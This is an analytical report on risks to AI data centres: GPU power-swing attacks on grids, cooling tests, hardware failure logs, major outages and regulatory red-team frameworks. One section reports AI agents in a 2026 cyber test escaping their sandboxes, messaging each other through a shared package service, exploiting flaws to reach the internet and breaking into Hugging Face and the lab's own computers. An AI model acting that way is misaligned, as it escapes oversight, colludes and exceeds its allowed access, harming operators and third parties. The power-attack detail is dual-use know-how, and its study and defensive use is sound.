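Most of the evidence about attacks on power and cooling comes from simulations and small test benches, because researchers have no electricity grid of their own to test on and few operators would let them experiment on the cooling of a busy data centre. This evidence suggests that a large training job can disturb the grid by accident, and that a customer might be able to do so on purpose. The power studies mostly treat cooling as a constant load, so they are of little use for understanding attacks on cooling.

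### Why training makes power demand swing

Tens of thousands of accelerator chips work in sync to train a large model. Each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and then all of them exchange results before any can start the next round. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to its idle power while it communicates. Because the chips go through these phases together during training, their power swings add up. When chips run a chatbot, users' requests arrive at random times, so the swings mostly cancel.

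*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing for 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Each draws 700 W at full power and about 100 W when idle, and the power supplies are 90% efficient, so demand from the grid changes by

100,000 × (700 W − 100 W) / 0.9 ≈ 66.7 MW.

This assumes that every chip drops to idle at the same moment.

The frequency of the swings matters as well as their size. Parts of a grid have natural frequencies, and repeated small pushes at one of those frequencies build up, as they do on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, list the frequencies that worry grid operators:

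| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Whole regions of the grid, against one another, over the long lines that join them |
| 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant, or in plants close together |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | The shafts of large turbine generators, which can twist until they crack |

In their production data from H100 racks, most of the energy in the swings was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps the two lower bands. They also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but the shaft frequencies they list start at 7 Hz, so only the weaker, faster components of these swings would reach those frequencies.

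### Bit2Watt

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) examines whether an ordinary tenant, with no access to a data centre's controls, could time its GPU work to cause harmful power swings. It studies swings thousands of times faster than those in the production data, on small local networks that get much of their power from distributed energy resources (DERs), such as solar panels and batteries. DERs connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. A conventional generator's heavy rotor resists sudden changes, but an inverter has no rotor and depends on its control software.

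Their analysis starts from the fact that a server's power supply keeps its power draw P constant, so it draws more current when the voltage V falls. The extra current lowers the voltage at the end of the line still further. For small changes, the server behaves like a negative resistance of −V²/P, which amplifies disturbances instead of damping them. The team checked that power stays nearly constant on a cluother of about 100 GPUs. When they changed the supply voltage by more than 10%, the cluster's power changed by only about 1%. They also tested a solar inverter and found that it was especially sensitive at certain high frequencies.

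The two main results, a harmonic distortion of 46.8% and a damping ratio of −0.27, come from a simulation of a 1 MW local system with 90% of its supply from DERs. About a quarter of the load came from 1,000 perfectly synchronised GPUs, and the rest was background load such as household appliances.

Mains current should be a smooth wave at a single frequency, here 50 Hz. Distortion adds components at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. If I₁ is the size of the main wave and I₂, I₃ and so on are the sizes of the harmonics, the total harmonic distortion is

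THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + …) / I₁.

At 46.8% distortion, the harmonics together are almost half as large as the main wave. Because the components add as squares, they raise the total current by a factor of √(1 + 0.468²), or about 10%, and the heating of a wire with fixed resistance by about 22%. Ji and colleagues' description of this as nearly half the current doing no useful work is therefore misleading. Still, even with only 10% DERs, the simulated distortion was 19.6%, above the 13% guideline they cite from an international standard.

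The damping ratio ζ describes whether an oscillation dies out. From one cycle to the next, its size changes by a factor of

e^(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

An oscillation grows when its damping ratio is negative. With 1,000 synchronised GPUs, the ratio was −0.27, so each swing would be nearly six times as large as the one before, until equipment reached its limits or a safety device disconnected it. With 200 GPUs, the ratio was positive, at 0.46, and each swing would shrink to 4% of the one before.

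These results assume that one customer controls a quarter of the local load and keeps every GPU synchronised, which strongly favours the attacker. The team estimates that timing errors of around 100 microseconds would weaken a 2,000 Hz swing by about 20%. That estimate seems to include only the drop in the peaks. The troughs would also rise, so the full range of a square-shaped swing would shrink by about 42%.

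The published formula for the GPU load lets demand swing by 400 kW, from −150 to 250 kW, although GPUs can't send power back to the grid and 1,000 of these cards draw at most 350 kW. Either the formula contains a misprint or the simulated swing was larger than the hardware could produce.

The experiments were much smaller. The team built an 8 kW test network with six GPUs, a solar emulator and a real inverter that drew about 40% of its power from the solar side. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation. But the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which bridges power cuts with batteries, turned part of the disturbance into slower distortion at 200 to 700 Hz. The ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above a suggested limit. The team reported no growing oscillation or shutdown on the bench. It based its warning about shutdowns on the standard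 response curves of protective relays. The experiments therefore support the mechanism, but not the figures of 46.8% and −0.27.

Ji and colleagues also simulated a cascading failure on a model of the European grid. A disturbance equal to 2% of demand led to the loss of 1,238 lines and 81% of the load. Europe's demand is hundreds of gigawatts, so 2% is several gigawatts, thousands of times the size of their local system. The simulation shows how fragile that model grid is after a large shock, but it doesn't show that a tenant could cause one.

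### Slower swings on larger grids

In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that a data centre's own power equipment largely absorbs power swings at frequencies of thousands of hertz. They studied a similar attacker, who rents many machines under false identities but causes swings below 5 Hz.

With permission, they also made part of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers vary its power use once a second, and measured the mains voltage at their laboratory about 1 km away. The voltage rose and fell once a second by 0.2 V, less than 0.2% of ordinary mains voltage. This was harmless, but it shows that a computing job can disturb the supply outside its own site. The team used only a small share of the machine, and used ordinary processors because the GPUs were not yet available.

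In a simulation with a 420 MW data centre, the power swings pushed the generators' automatic controls to their limits, so they could no longer damp the oscillation. One generator responded about nine times as strongly as a simpler model had predicted. The team had cut that generator's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, to 70% of normal to make the effect easier to see. The oscillation stayed bounded, unlike the one in Bit2Watt, but its damping ratio was only about 0.5%.

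Harmful swings in power demand can occur without an attacker. Alexakis and colleagues simulated a site where three uncoordinated training jobs used 40% of the power, and the site's total demand swung by 29%. When they spread the same demand evenly over many jobs, the total swung by 12%.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, simulated seven 1 GW data centres on a model of the western North American grid, with no attacker. The grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, swung over a range of about 0.2 Hz. Halving the generators' inertia widened the range to more than 0.4 Hz. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources reduced inertia even more, but the swings were smaller than in the original case. The altered grid no longer had an unstable natural frequency near 1 Hz, where the data centres' demand was swinging.

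Spreading the data centres out made the oscillations worse, because they then excited several natural frequencies at once. But the model grid was unstable at some frequencies before Ko and Zhu added any data centres. Operators try not to run a grid in that state, so the simulated oscillations are probably larger than real ones would be.

*Dynamic Modeling of Data-Center Power Delivery for Power System Resonance Analysis* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) models the equipment between the grid and the chips. In the model, this equipment amplifies power swings at around 2 to 6 Hz and filters out those above about 20 Hz. Engineers have observed a 14.7 Hz oscillation at a real data centre, which is outside the amplified range, so the model may not cover every important mechanism. It also covers only normal operation, in which all power passes through the UPS. When a site bypasses the UPS, for example during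 maintenance, the power takes a different path and the filtering could be different.

| Study | Swings studied | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Thousands of hertz | Simulations and an 8 kW bench | Severe distortion and instability in simulation, milder distortion on the bench |
| Alexakis and colleagues | Below 5 Hz | Simulations, a 9 kW bench and a supercomputer | Strong oscillations in simulation, a tiny but measurable one in the real supply |
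| Ko and Zhu | Mostly 0.5 to 1.5 Hz | Simulations | Large oscillations when demand matches a natural frequency |
| Zhao and Zhao | A wide range | Simulations | Amplification at 2 to 6 Hz, filtering above 20 Hz |

The studies agree that slow swings can reach the wider grid and are much worse when they match a natural frequency. Their results on fast swings differ, partly because their models include different physics. Grid models of the kind Ko and Zhu used average over each mains cycle, so they can't show the harmonics in Bit2Watt. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends detailed waveform models for this reason. If an averaged model shows no problem, that isn't evidence that a fast attack would fail.

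The teams also got different results from the GPUs themselves. Ji and colleagues measured GPU power changing thousands of times a second, while the GPU that Alexakis and colleagues tested stopped following commands above about 5 Hz. The teams used different cards and programs, so an operator would have to test its own hardware to know which result applies.

### Cooling and building controls

Alexakis and colleagues treat cooling as part of a constant base load, and Ko and Zhu do much the same. Neither simulation tests what happens if an intruder stops a pump, changes a temperature setting or falsifies a sensor reading. The NIST draft on data-centre security also omits these cooling controls.

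Live tests of cooling are risky because heat builds up quickly. Suppose a liquid-cooled rack gives off 120 kW and its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. Warming a litre of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 kJ. If the plant stops removing heat from the loop, the water warms by

120 / (100 × 4.2) ≈ 0.29 °C per second,

or 20 °C in about 70 seconds. The metal in the rack would slow this somewhat, and chips normally reduce their speed or switch off before they are damaged. But a tester who stopped the wrong pump would have little time to correct the mistake, and every customer in the hall might lose service.

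Even a harmless-looking test can go wrong. Controllers for pumps and valves often stay in use for decades, many execute commands without verifying the sender, and some crash when they receive an unexpected message. NIST's guide to industrial control systems describes a routine network scan that froze a controller in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A test can also break physical equipment, such as a compressor, which restarting the controller won't repair.

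One alternative is to test on a machine that the owner can do without. In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory connected a 2.25 MW diesel generator to an isolated part of the laboratory's grid and sent commands that repeatedly disconnected it and reconnected it out of step with the grid. Each reconnection forced the rotor back into step, and within minutes the generator was smoking and unusable. The test showed more convincingly than any simulation could have that digital commands alone can destroy a large machine. It did not examine how an attacker would get into the control system, and it covered only one generator. A similar test on a spare pump or chiller could show whether its safety devices work when its controller sends harmful commands.

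A digital twin is a software model of a particular plant, updated with measurements from it. Testers can give it commands that would be too dangerous to try on the real plant, and repeat them under many conditions. But the twin contains only the behaviour its builders knew about. If they left out a valve that sticks or a hidden link between two cooling loops, the twin will look safer than the plant. Operators can check the twin during planned maintenance, for example by comparing predicted and measured temperatures after a pump is switched off.

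An isolated test bench replaces part of the model with real equipment. To test power, Alexakis and colleagues connected 20 real servers through an amplifier to a live simulation of the Saudi grid. The servers drew about 9 kW, and the simulation multiplied their demand by over 100,000 to represent a 1 GW site. This preserved the real behaviour of the power supplies but assumed that a huge site would behave like 20 servers in one room. A cooling bench could use the plant's real controllers and firmware with simulated pumps and temperatures. Testers could then find out, without endangering a working hall, whether an intruder can turn off an alarm or override a limit.

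### Testing the defences against an adversary

Ko and Zhu found that reducing power swings at their source worked better than adding damping to the grid. Engineers have several methods for reducing swings at the source, but they have mostly tested them on ordinary training jobs, whose owners want the methods to work.

Software smoothing gives GPUs extra work whenever their power draw would otherwise fall, which wastes energy. Choukse and colleagues built such a system, Firefly, which slowed training by less than 5% but needs the customer's cooperation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar program that completely removed the power pulses from training on a region-scale cluster, but it runs only if someone turns on a particular setting. A hostile customer could presumably leave that setting off, so software smoothing is useful against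 accidents but weak against attacks unless the provider can enforce it.

Limits in the hardware are harder to avoid. Nvidia's GB200 can limit how fast its power draw changes and keep it above a set minimum during a job. Nvidia notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, so gradual changes also give them more time. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the minimum at 90% of the GPU's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can vary by 20% of the rated level. This defence would not be enough if a grid operator allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

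Both the provider and the customer's software can program these limits, so a red team should rent a machine as an ordinary customer and try to loosen them. If the provider sets the limits through the BMC, the team should also check whether a flaw in it lets an intruder remove them. The feature's lifetime depends on how heavily it is used, so the team should measure how quickly a hostile workload would wear it out.

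Batteries and capacitors in the racks can supply power during the peaks and recharge during the troughs. They waste less energy, but slow changes need much more storage than fast ones. If demand swings by ΔP, is high for a fraction d of each cycle, and repeats every T seconds, the storage needed to flatten it, ignoring losses, is

E = ΔP × d(1 − d) × T.

For the 66.7 MW swing, with d at 0.8, this is about 3 kWh for a one-second cycle and 30 kWh for a ten-second one. If the whole job stopped at once and the batteries had to spread the drop evenly over 30 seconds, they would need to absorb about 280 kWh. An adversarial test should start with the batteries nearly full or nearly empty, keep the swings going for hours, and include sudden stops, because an attacker would wait for conditions that a short test with half-charged batteries would miss.

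Monitoring has to be fast enough to detect power swings. In the Bit2Watt experiments, the rack's power meter took one reading a second and the baseboard management controller (BMC) took up to 1,000 a second. Detecting a regular swing takes more than two readings per cycle, so the rack meter could miss even a 1 Hz swing and the BMC would miss one at 2,000 Hz. Ji and colleagues detected the attack much more reliably with dedicated physical sensors.

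Alexakis and colleagues tested a system that identifies the jobs contributing most to an oscillation and delays some of them so that their peaks no longer coincide. On the test bench, it reduced the simulated site's swings by 84%. It was less effective when the jobs were irregular, removing only 40% to 50% of the oscillation's energy when their timing varied by 10%. The attacker in the bench test kept to a fixed pattern and did not respond to the defence, so a red team should vary its timing, split its work among several accounts and refuse to accept delays.

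Choukse and colleagues also propose an emergency system that disconnects equipment if gentler measures fail. An attacker might trigger it to shut down other customers' jobs, so testers should count how many harmless jobs it stops as well as how many attacks it detects.

The supercomputer experiment is a reasonable model for a live test of these defences. The testers had permission, used a small share of the machine and measured the effect outside the site. A commercial operator should also tell the grid company in advance, begin on an isolated rack, and set a limit at which the test stops automatically. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) notes that industry guidance already calls for new oscillation studies when large, variable loads connect to the grid. Those studies could include a scenario in which a customer deliberately tries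 to cause an oscillation.

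## What operating records and real incidents show

Error logs and post-mortems (operators' accounts of what went wrong) can point to weaknesses that testers did not think of, because these records cover whatever breaks in a working data centre, not only what a tester chose to attack. The logs show that faulty hardware interrupts large training jobs several times a day. Several of the biggest outages since 2024 had other causes, including a timing bug, a failed cooling plant and, in the Gulf, drone strikes.

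### How often the hardware fails

In 2024 Meta published figures for 54 days of training Llama 3, a large open model, on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats the main figures. The job had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of them.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) provides the newest fleet data, reporting 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on 32,000 GPUs. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, the whole job stopped about nine times a day. Llama 3's rate works out at nearly four per 1,000 servers, so the newer job was interrupted about 40% less often for its size. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions. High-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause, with 155 interruptions (23%), while faulty computing circuits caused another 50. Even so, the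 job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

Some of these failures had a shared cause. A growing number of the job's storage drives failed because of one bug in their firmware.

Jobs on more chips stop more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. Llama 3's failure rate gives the same figure for a cluster that size, but the newer rate gives a failure about every 50 minutes.

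*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compares two generations of Nvidia accelerator on Delta, a University of Illinois system shared by researchers across the United States. It uses two and a half years of logs for 448 A100s and five months of logs for 608 H100s.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Hours between uncorrectable memory errors, per GPU | 283,271 | 88,768 |
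| Failures of the GPU's system processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors on the NVLink connections | 1,922 | 0 |
| Time that a server was available | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The H100's memory failed 3.2 times as often as the A100's, mainly because there was more of it. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 34 errors on the A100s and 24 on the H100s. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 5, and a few defective cards may have caused many of the H100 errors.

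The A100's biggest weakness was its system processor, a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work. Cui and colleagues attribute its failures to firmware bugs or heavy workloads. When it failed, the GPU almost always became unusable until someone reset it, and one failure took a server out of service for 23 hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends turning this processor off.

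The Delta logs also cover the kind of memory error that GPUThor caused on workstation cards. On the H100 server cards, replacing the damaged row or stopping only the affected program limited the damage from 92% of uncorrectable errors. Eight attempts to replace a row failed because the card had no spare rows left.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions came from silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated such corruption happened every week or two during Gemini training. Both figures include only the cases the companies noticed.

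The defects that factory tests miss are often slight and cause errors only under heavy load or after long use. Error-correcting code protects stored data, but many arithmetic circuits have no such protection. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults inside a data-centre GPU and found patterns of several wrong bits at once, often across calculations that the chip runs as a group. Experiments that flip a single bit may therefore imitate a defective chip poorly.

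Because chips exchange results throughout training, one bad chip can affect the whole model. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected intermittent faults while training small models. Some faults had no more effect than ordinary rounding errors. Others made the model's errors jump briefly or pushed its weights permanently off course.

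Cloud companies test their machines for defective chips and withdraw any machine that gives wrong results. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied servers that one company had withdrawn for this reason. Such tests can miss a defect that appears only under particular conditions, so the team behind the 32,000-GPU job used training as the test. It repeated the same short piece of training on a single server, set up so that every run should end with identical weights. Any difference pointed to a fault in that server, and the team traced its numerical errors to seven servers.

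Software can also check for errors while a job runs and repeat the last training step if something looks wrong. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested such a detector on two small models. The detector caught 71% of injected faults in one and 63% in the other. It caught about four in five faults that changed 100,000 values, but only about two in five that changed ten. An attacker who altered a few well-chosen values would probably be even harder to detect.

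The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps. If a step takes ten seconds, that would be about 37 false alarms a week, compared with perhaps one real fault. This is tolerable because each alarm requires repeating only one step, but an operator could not treat every alarm as a sign of a bad chip.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began with a timing bug in the company's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB is a database that many AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and AWS updates those addresses automatically. For reliability, AWS ran three copies of the updating program in separate groups of data centres.

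On 19 October, one copy of the software that updates DynamoDB's addresses was running unusually slowly. While it worked through an old list of addresses, a second copy installed a newer list and began deleting outdated lists. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second copy deleted as outdated. This left DynamoDB with no address, and the automatic system could not repair the record. The bug could occur only because there was more than one copy, which AWS had arranged to provide a backup.

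Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted fourteen and a half. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them because it depended on DynamoDB. When the database came back, this software tried to re-establish contact with all of them and was overwhelmed by the backlog. AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Later, a backlog of network settings made healthy equipment fail its health checks, so automatic systems removed it from service.

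Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, but customers could not reliably start new ones. Redshift, a data-analysis service, relied on a login service in the failed Virginia region wherever it ran, so some customers in other parts of the world also lost access to it for about an hour and a half.

### Cooling failures

On 19 August 2026 a storm hit a building used by Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs. According to Nebius's *Incident post-mortem analysis*, the storm disabled the chilled-water plant and the building management system that monitored it, so neither Nebius nor the building's operator received a cooling alarm. Nebius's own dashboards showed the temperature rising from about 09:15 UTC, but nobody had set an alert on it. Engineers got their first warning an hour later, when components were already too hot. The air entering the servers reached 58.5 °C.

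About a third of the region's virtual machines stopped. The building's temperature stabilized about six hours after the storm, but full recovery took around 24 hours. Nebius had designed its automatic recovery system for single failures, so the system tried to restart each machine only once, and about two-thirds of the attempts failed. A separate bug left hundreds of machines without their disks. Nebius's service for running AI models was partly or fully unavailable in the region for almost ten hours. The service kept answering requests elsewhere, but customers had trouble adding capacity because that function depended on the failed region.

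A month earlier, a three-millisecond voltage drop had led to an outage of nearly 15 hours at a data centre in the Netherlands that Google uses. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the drop knocked out the controller for the chillers. The chillers still had power, but the controller did not restart the water pumps, and the backup cooling was unavailable because of construction work. One backup power system also failed, and a row of servers lost power when an overload tripped a breaker during the switch to the other supply. The outage affected at least 20 customers of one service and nine of another.

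The Stack reported that overheating at an AWS site in Virginia in May 2026 halted trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Fire can do more lasting damage. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* describes a fire at a South Korean government site that disrupted about 647 public systems, some for much longer than a few days.

### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia, and about 1,500 MW of data centre demand then disappeared from the grid. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, explains the sequence in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it, as it should, in case the fault was temporary. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused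 another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

Many of the data centres counted these dips. Typically, after three in one minute, a site switched to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counted about 60 separate connection points. Losing the largest one alone would have disconnected 85 MW. The rest of the loss came from protection rules the sites shared.

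The data centres had their own power, so the danger was to the grid. When demand falls suddenly, generators supply too much power, and both frequency and voltage rise. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024, but operators had to lower the voltage.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the lost load at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on the grid that PJM runs across much of the eastern United States. The apparent cause was a power-line connection that overheated because someone had tightened its bolts incorrectly. About three-quarters of the load disconnected first, from this shared cause. That raised the voltage, which started a cascade that disconnected the rest about a minute later. The data centres reconnected within 30 minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

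The disturbances in Virginia started outside the data centres, unlike the one in the Bit2Watt simulations, and the data centres' protective equipment then made them worse. NERC had warned about this after the first event, but according to the presentation on the second, minimum standards for staying connected through a voltage dip would probably not take effect until 2027.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

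In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to AWS, quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and putting out the fires caused water damage. Kahn (2026) reports that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

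AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. A customer with copies in several zones can withstand a fire or power cut in one. But in April a second zone in Bahrain went down and took the whole region offline. *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that at the end of that month 37 services in the UAE still had problems and AWS expected recovery there to take several months.

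On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups where they had them.

The zones were in the same area, within range of the same enemy. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have since suggested putting data centres underground. Keeping a copy of the data in another part of the world would protect against more kinds of disaster, though some customers may have legal reasons to keep data in the country.

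### OpenAI's agents leave their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no access to the internet or to one another. The agents sometimes needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal service that supplied them. That service could reach the internet, and hundreds of sandboxes used the same login for it, so they shared one connection to the outside.

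OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents then left messages for one another in the package service and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July. Looking for ways to pass their tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and ran commands on dozens of its servers. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customers' data.

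OpenAI had missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents crashed the package service by overloading it. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service, closed the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by a different route. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved.

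The sandboxes failed because of something outside them, the shared login. It let the agents exchange messages without exploiting any flaw, so even perfectly secure sandboxes would not have stopped them. The failed repair in July also shows that closing one route is not enough while the service behind it stays connected to both sides. OpenAI later removed the package service from this environment. It also concluded that it needs several independent controls for each purpose, and it recommends using AI agents as a continuous red team because small changes to a system can reopen gaps.

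Outside investigators checked only part of this account. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two people to work at OpenAI alongside a researcher from Redwood Research for a total of six days. They focused on events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier missed warnings and of the attack on OpenAI's own computers therefore comes mainly from the company, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

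### What would have found these weaknesses

Hindsight makes a weakness look easy to find, so these judgements are probably generous to all three methods.

| Incident | Red team | Recovery drill | Maintenance or routine review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | Unlikely to find the timing bug | Likely to find the failed restart | Might find the bug in the code |
| Nebius, 2026 | Likely to find the monitoring gap | Likely | Likely to find the missing alert |
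| Google, 2026 | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Virginia, 2024 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Might prevent the line fault only |
| Gulf strikes, 2026 | Likely, on paper | Likely to find missing backups | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Likely | Unlikely | Might find the shared login |

Recovery drills would probably have helped in four of the six cases, because much of the harm came from slow or failed recovery. Nebius had begun a programme for restoring a whole region but had not yet run full drills. AWS is adding tests of the recovery process that collapsed. Google's partner could have learned from testing how the chiller controller handled a brief loss of power, and has since given the controller a temporary backup power supply.

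The Virginia weakness was harder to find because every site did what its owner intended. A red team at one data centre would have seen the site switch safely to backup power and reported a success. Better maintenance might have prevented that particular line fault, but another would eventually have occurred. Only someone who compared the settings of many sites, or simulated them together with the grid, could have found the problem. NERC now advises grid companies to require models of how large customers respond to voltage dips.

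Red teaming suits the OpenAI case best. A red team trying to reach the internet from a sandbox would probably have targeted the package service, which was an obvious choice. But a human team with a few weeks might not have found the unknown flaws that large numbers of persistent agents found. The team would also have had to check the company's response to alerts, since monitoring produced useful alerts that did not stop the tests.

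These causes overlap only partly with what laboratory teams study. Researchers who attack GPU memory or confidential computing usually examine one product closely. In the AWS, Virginia and OpenAI incidents, the damage depended on connections between systems that different people ran. None of the six involved Rowhammer, a stolen attestation key or a tenant who manipulated power demand. Laboratory work is still relevant to real attacks, since attackers have used a BMC flaw that security researchers found. But an operator with a limited budget would have good reason to rehearse a regional restart before paying for a new study of its memory chips.

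The absence of Rowhammer from these records is weak evidence that nobody has used it. Logs such as Delta's count uncorrectable memory errors but don't record why a bit flipped. On a system with many users, an operator could mistake an attack for a defective card, replace the card and never investigate. This mistake is less likely on a training cluster with only one customer.

Companies also decide what to publish. AWS promises a public summary when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, such as a total power failure. Near misses and small faults that could reveal a shared weakness earlier don't meet that threshold. Model theft might not meet it either, because it can happen without interrupting a service. Published explanations can also be selective. Google's report gives the three-millisecond voltage drop as the root cause, although the pumps would probably have kept running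 if the controller had had its own backup power.

Accident rates are a particularly poor guide to attacks. The backup cooling in the Netherlands happened to be out of use when the voltage dropped, but an attacker who knew about the construction work could have timed an attack to coincide with it. Attackers' motives can also change faster than failure rates do. Complete records of AWS outages up to February 2026 would have given an analyst little reason to expect the company to lose data in two countries within weeks.

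## Live red-team exercises on whole organisations

Financial regulators have professional testers attack banks, without telling the banks' security staff, to see how the banks would cope with a deliberate attack. The UK programme, CBEST, began in 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* describes the programme's purpose as strengthening both the tested firm and the wider financial system. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework works similarly, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires the most important financial firms to undergo such tests.

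### How a threat-led test works

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the EU procedure. An authority first decides which firms must take part, based partly on how much others depend on them and whether another firm could replace them. The list normally includes systemically important banks, clearing houses, and payment companies that handled over €150 billion in each of the past two years. Inside the firm, a small control team runs the test and keeps it secret from nearly everyone else, above all the defenders. The test has five steps:

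1. The firm chooses which critical functions to test, such as payments. It considers the harm to the financial system if the function failed and how easily customers could switch to a substitute. The board and the authority both approve the choice.
2. An outside threat intelligence company spends about four weeks working out who would plausibly attack the firm, and how. The control team then picks at least three scenarios, one of which may involve a threat that does not exist yet.
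3. The red team attacks the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, aiming for agreed targets called flags. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login.
4. The firm tells the defenders about the test. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay it together, and they also try routes that the red team had no time for.
5. The firm sends the authority a repair plan, which gives the cause of each weakness, the people who will fix it and the risk of leaving it alone.

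Leg-ups are a compromise, made because twelve weeks is short compared with the time a government might spend getting in. Without them, a team that failed at the first barrier would learn nothing about the defences behind it. But readers of the results need to know which steps the team managed alone.

The procedure is also slow. A firm has six months to define the scope. If it takes the full six months and the later steps take the times given in the rules, the repair plan arrives about 60 weeks after the authority's notice. An AI data centre might have different accelerators and firmware by then.

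### What the tests of UK firms found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* combines the findings of 13 tests on banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets and payment systems. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or a malicious insider. Testers exploited weaknesses in five areas:

- Some computers lacked security updates or had inconsistent settings, and some sensitive data had no strong encryption.
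- Passwords were weak, and some accounts had more privileges than they needed.
- Poorly tuned alarms missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms did not inspect their network traffic properly.
- Networks had too little separation between critical systems, or between development and live systems.
- Staff fell for phishing emails or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and help desks gave access to callers without properly checking who they were.

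The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. The success rate is unknown because the regulators don't report how many tactics failed. They also don't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, so a few poorly defended firms could account for much of the total.

The same basic problems keep coming back. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, and it singles out weak patching and identity controls. The regulators blame quick fixes that leave the underlying cause in place. Since the published findings don't name firms, outsiders can't tell whether the same firms fail repeatedly or different firms fail in the same way.

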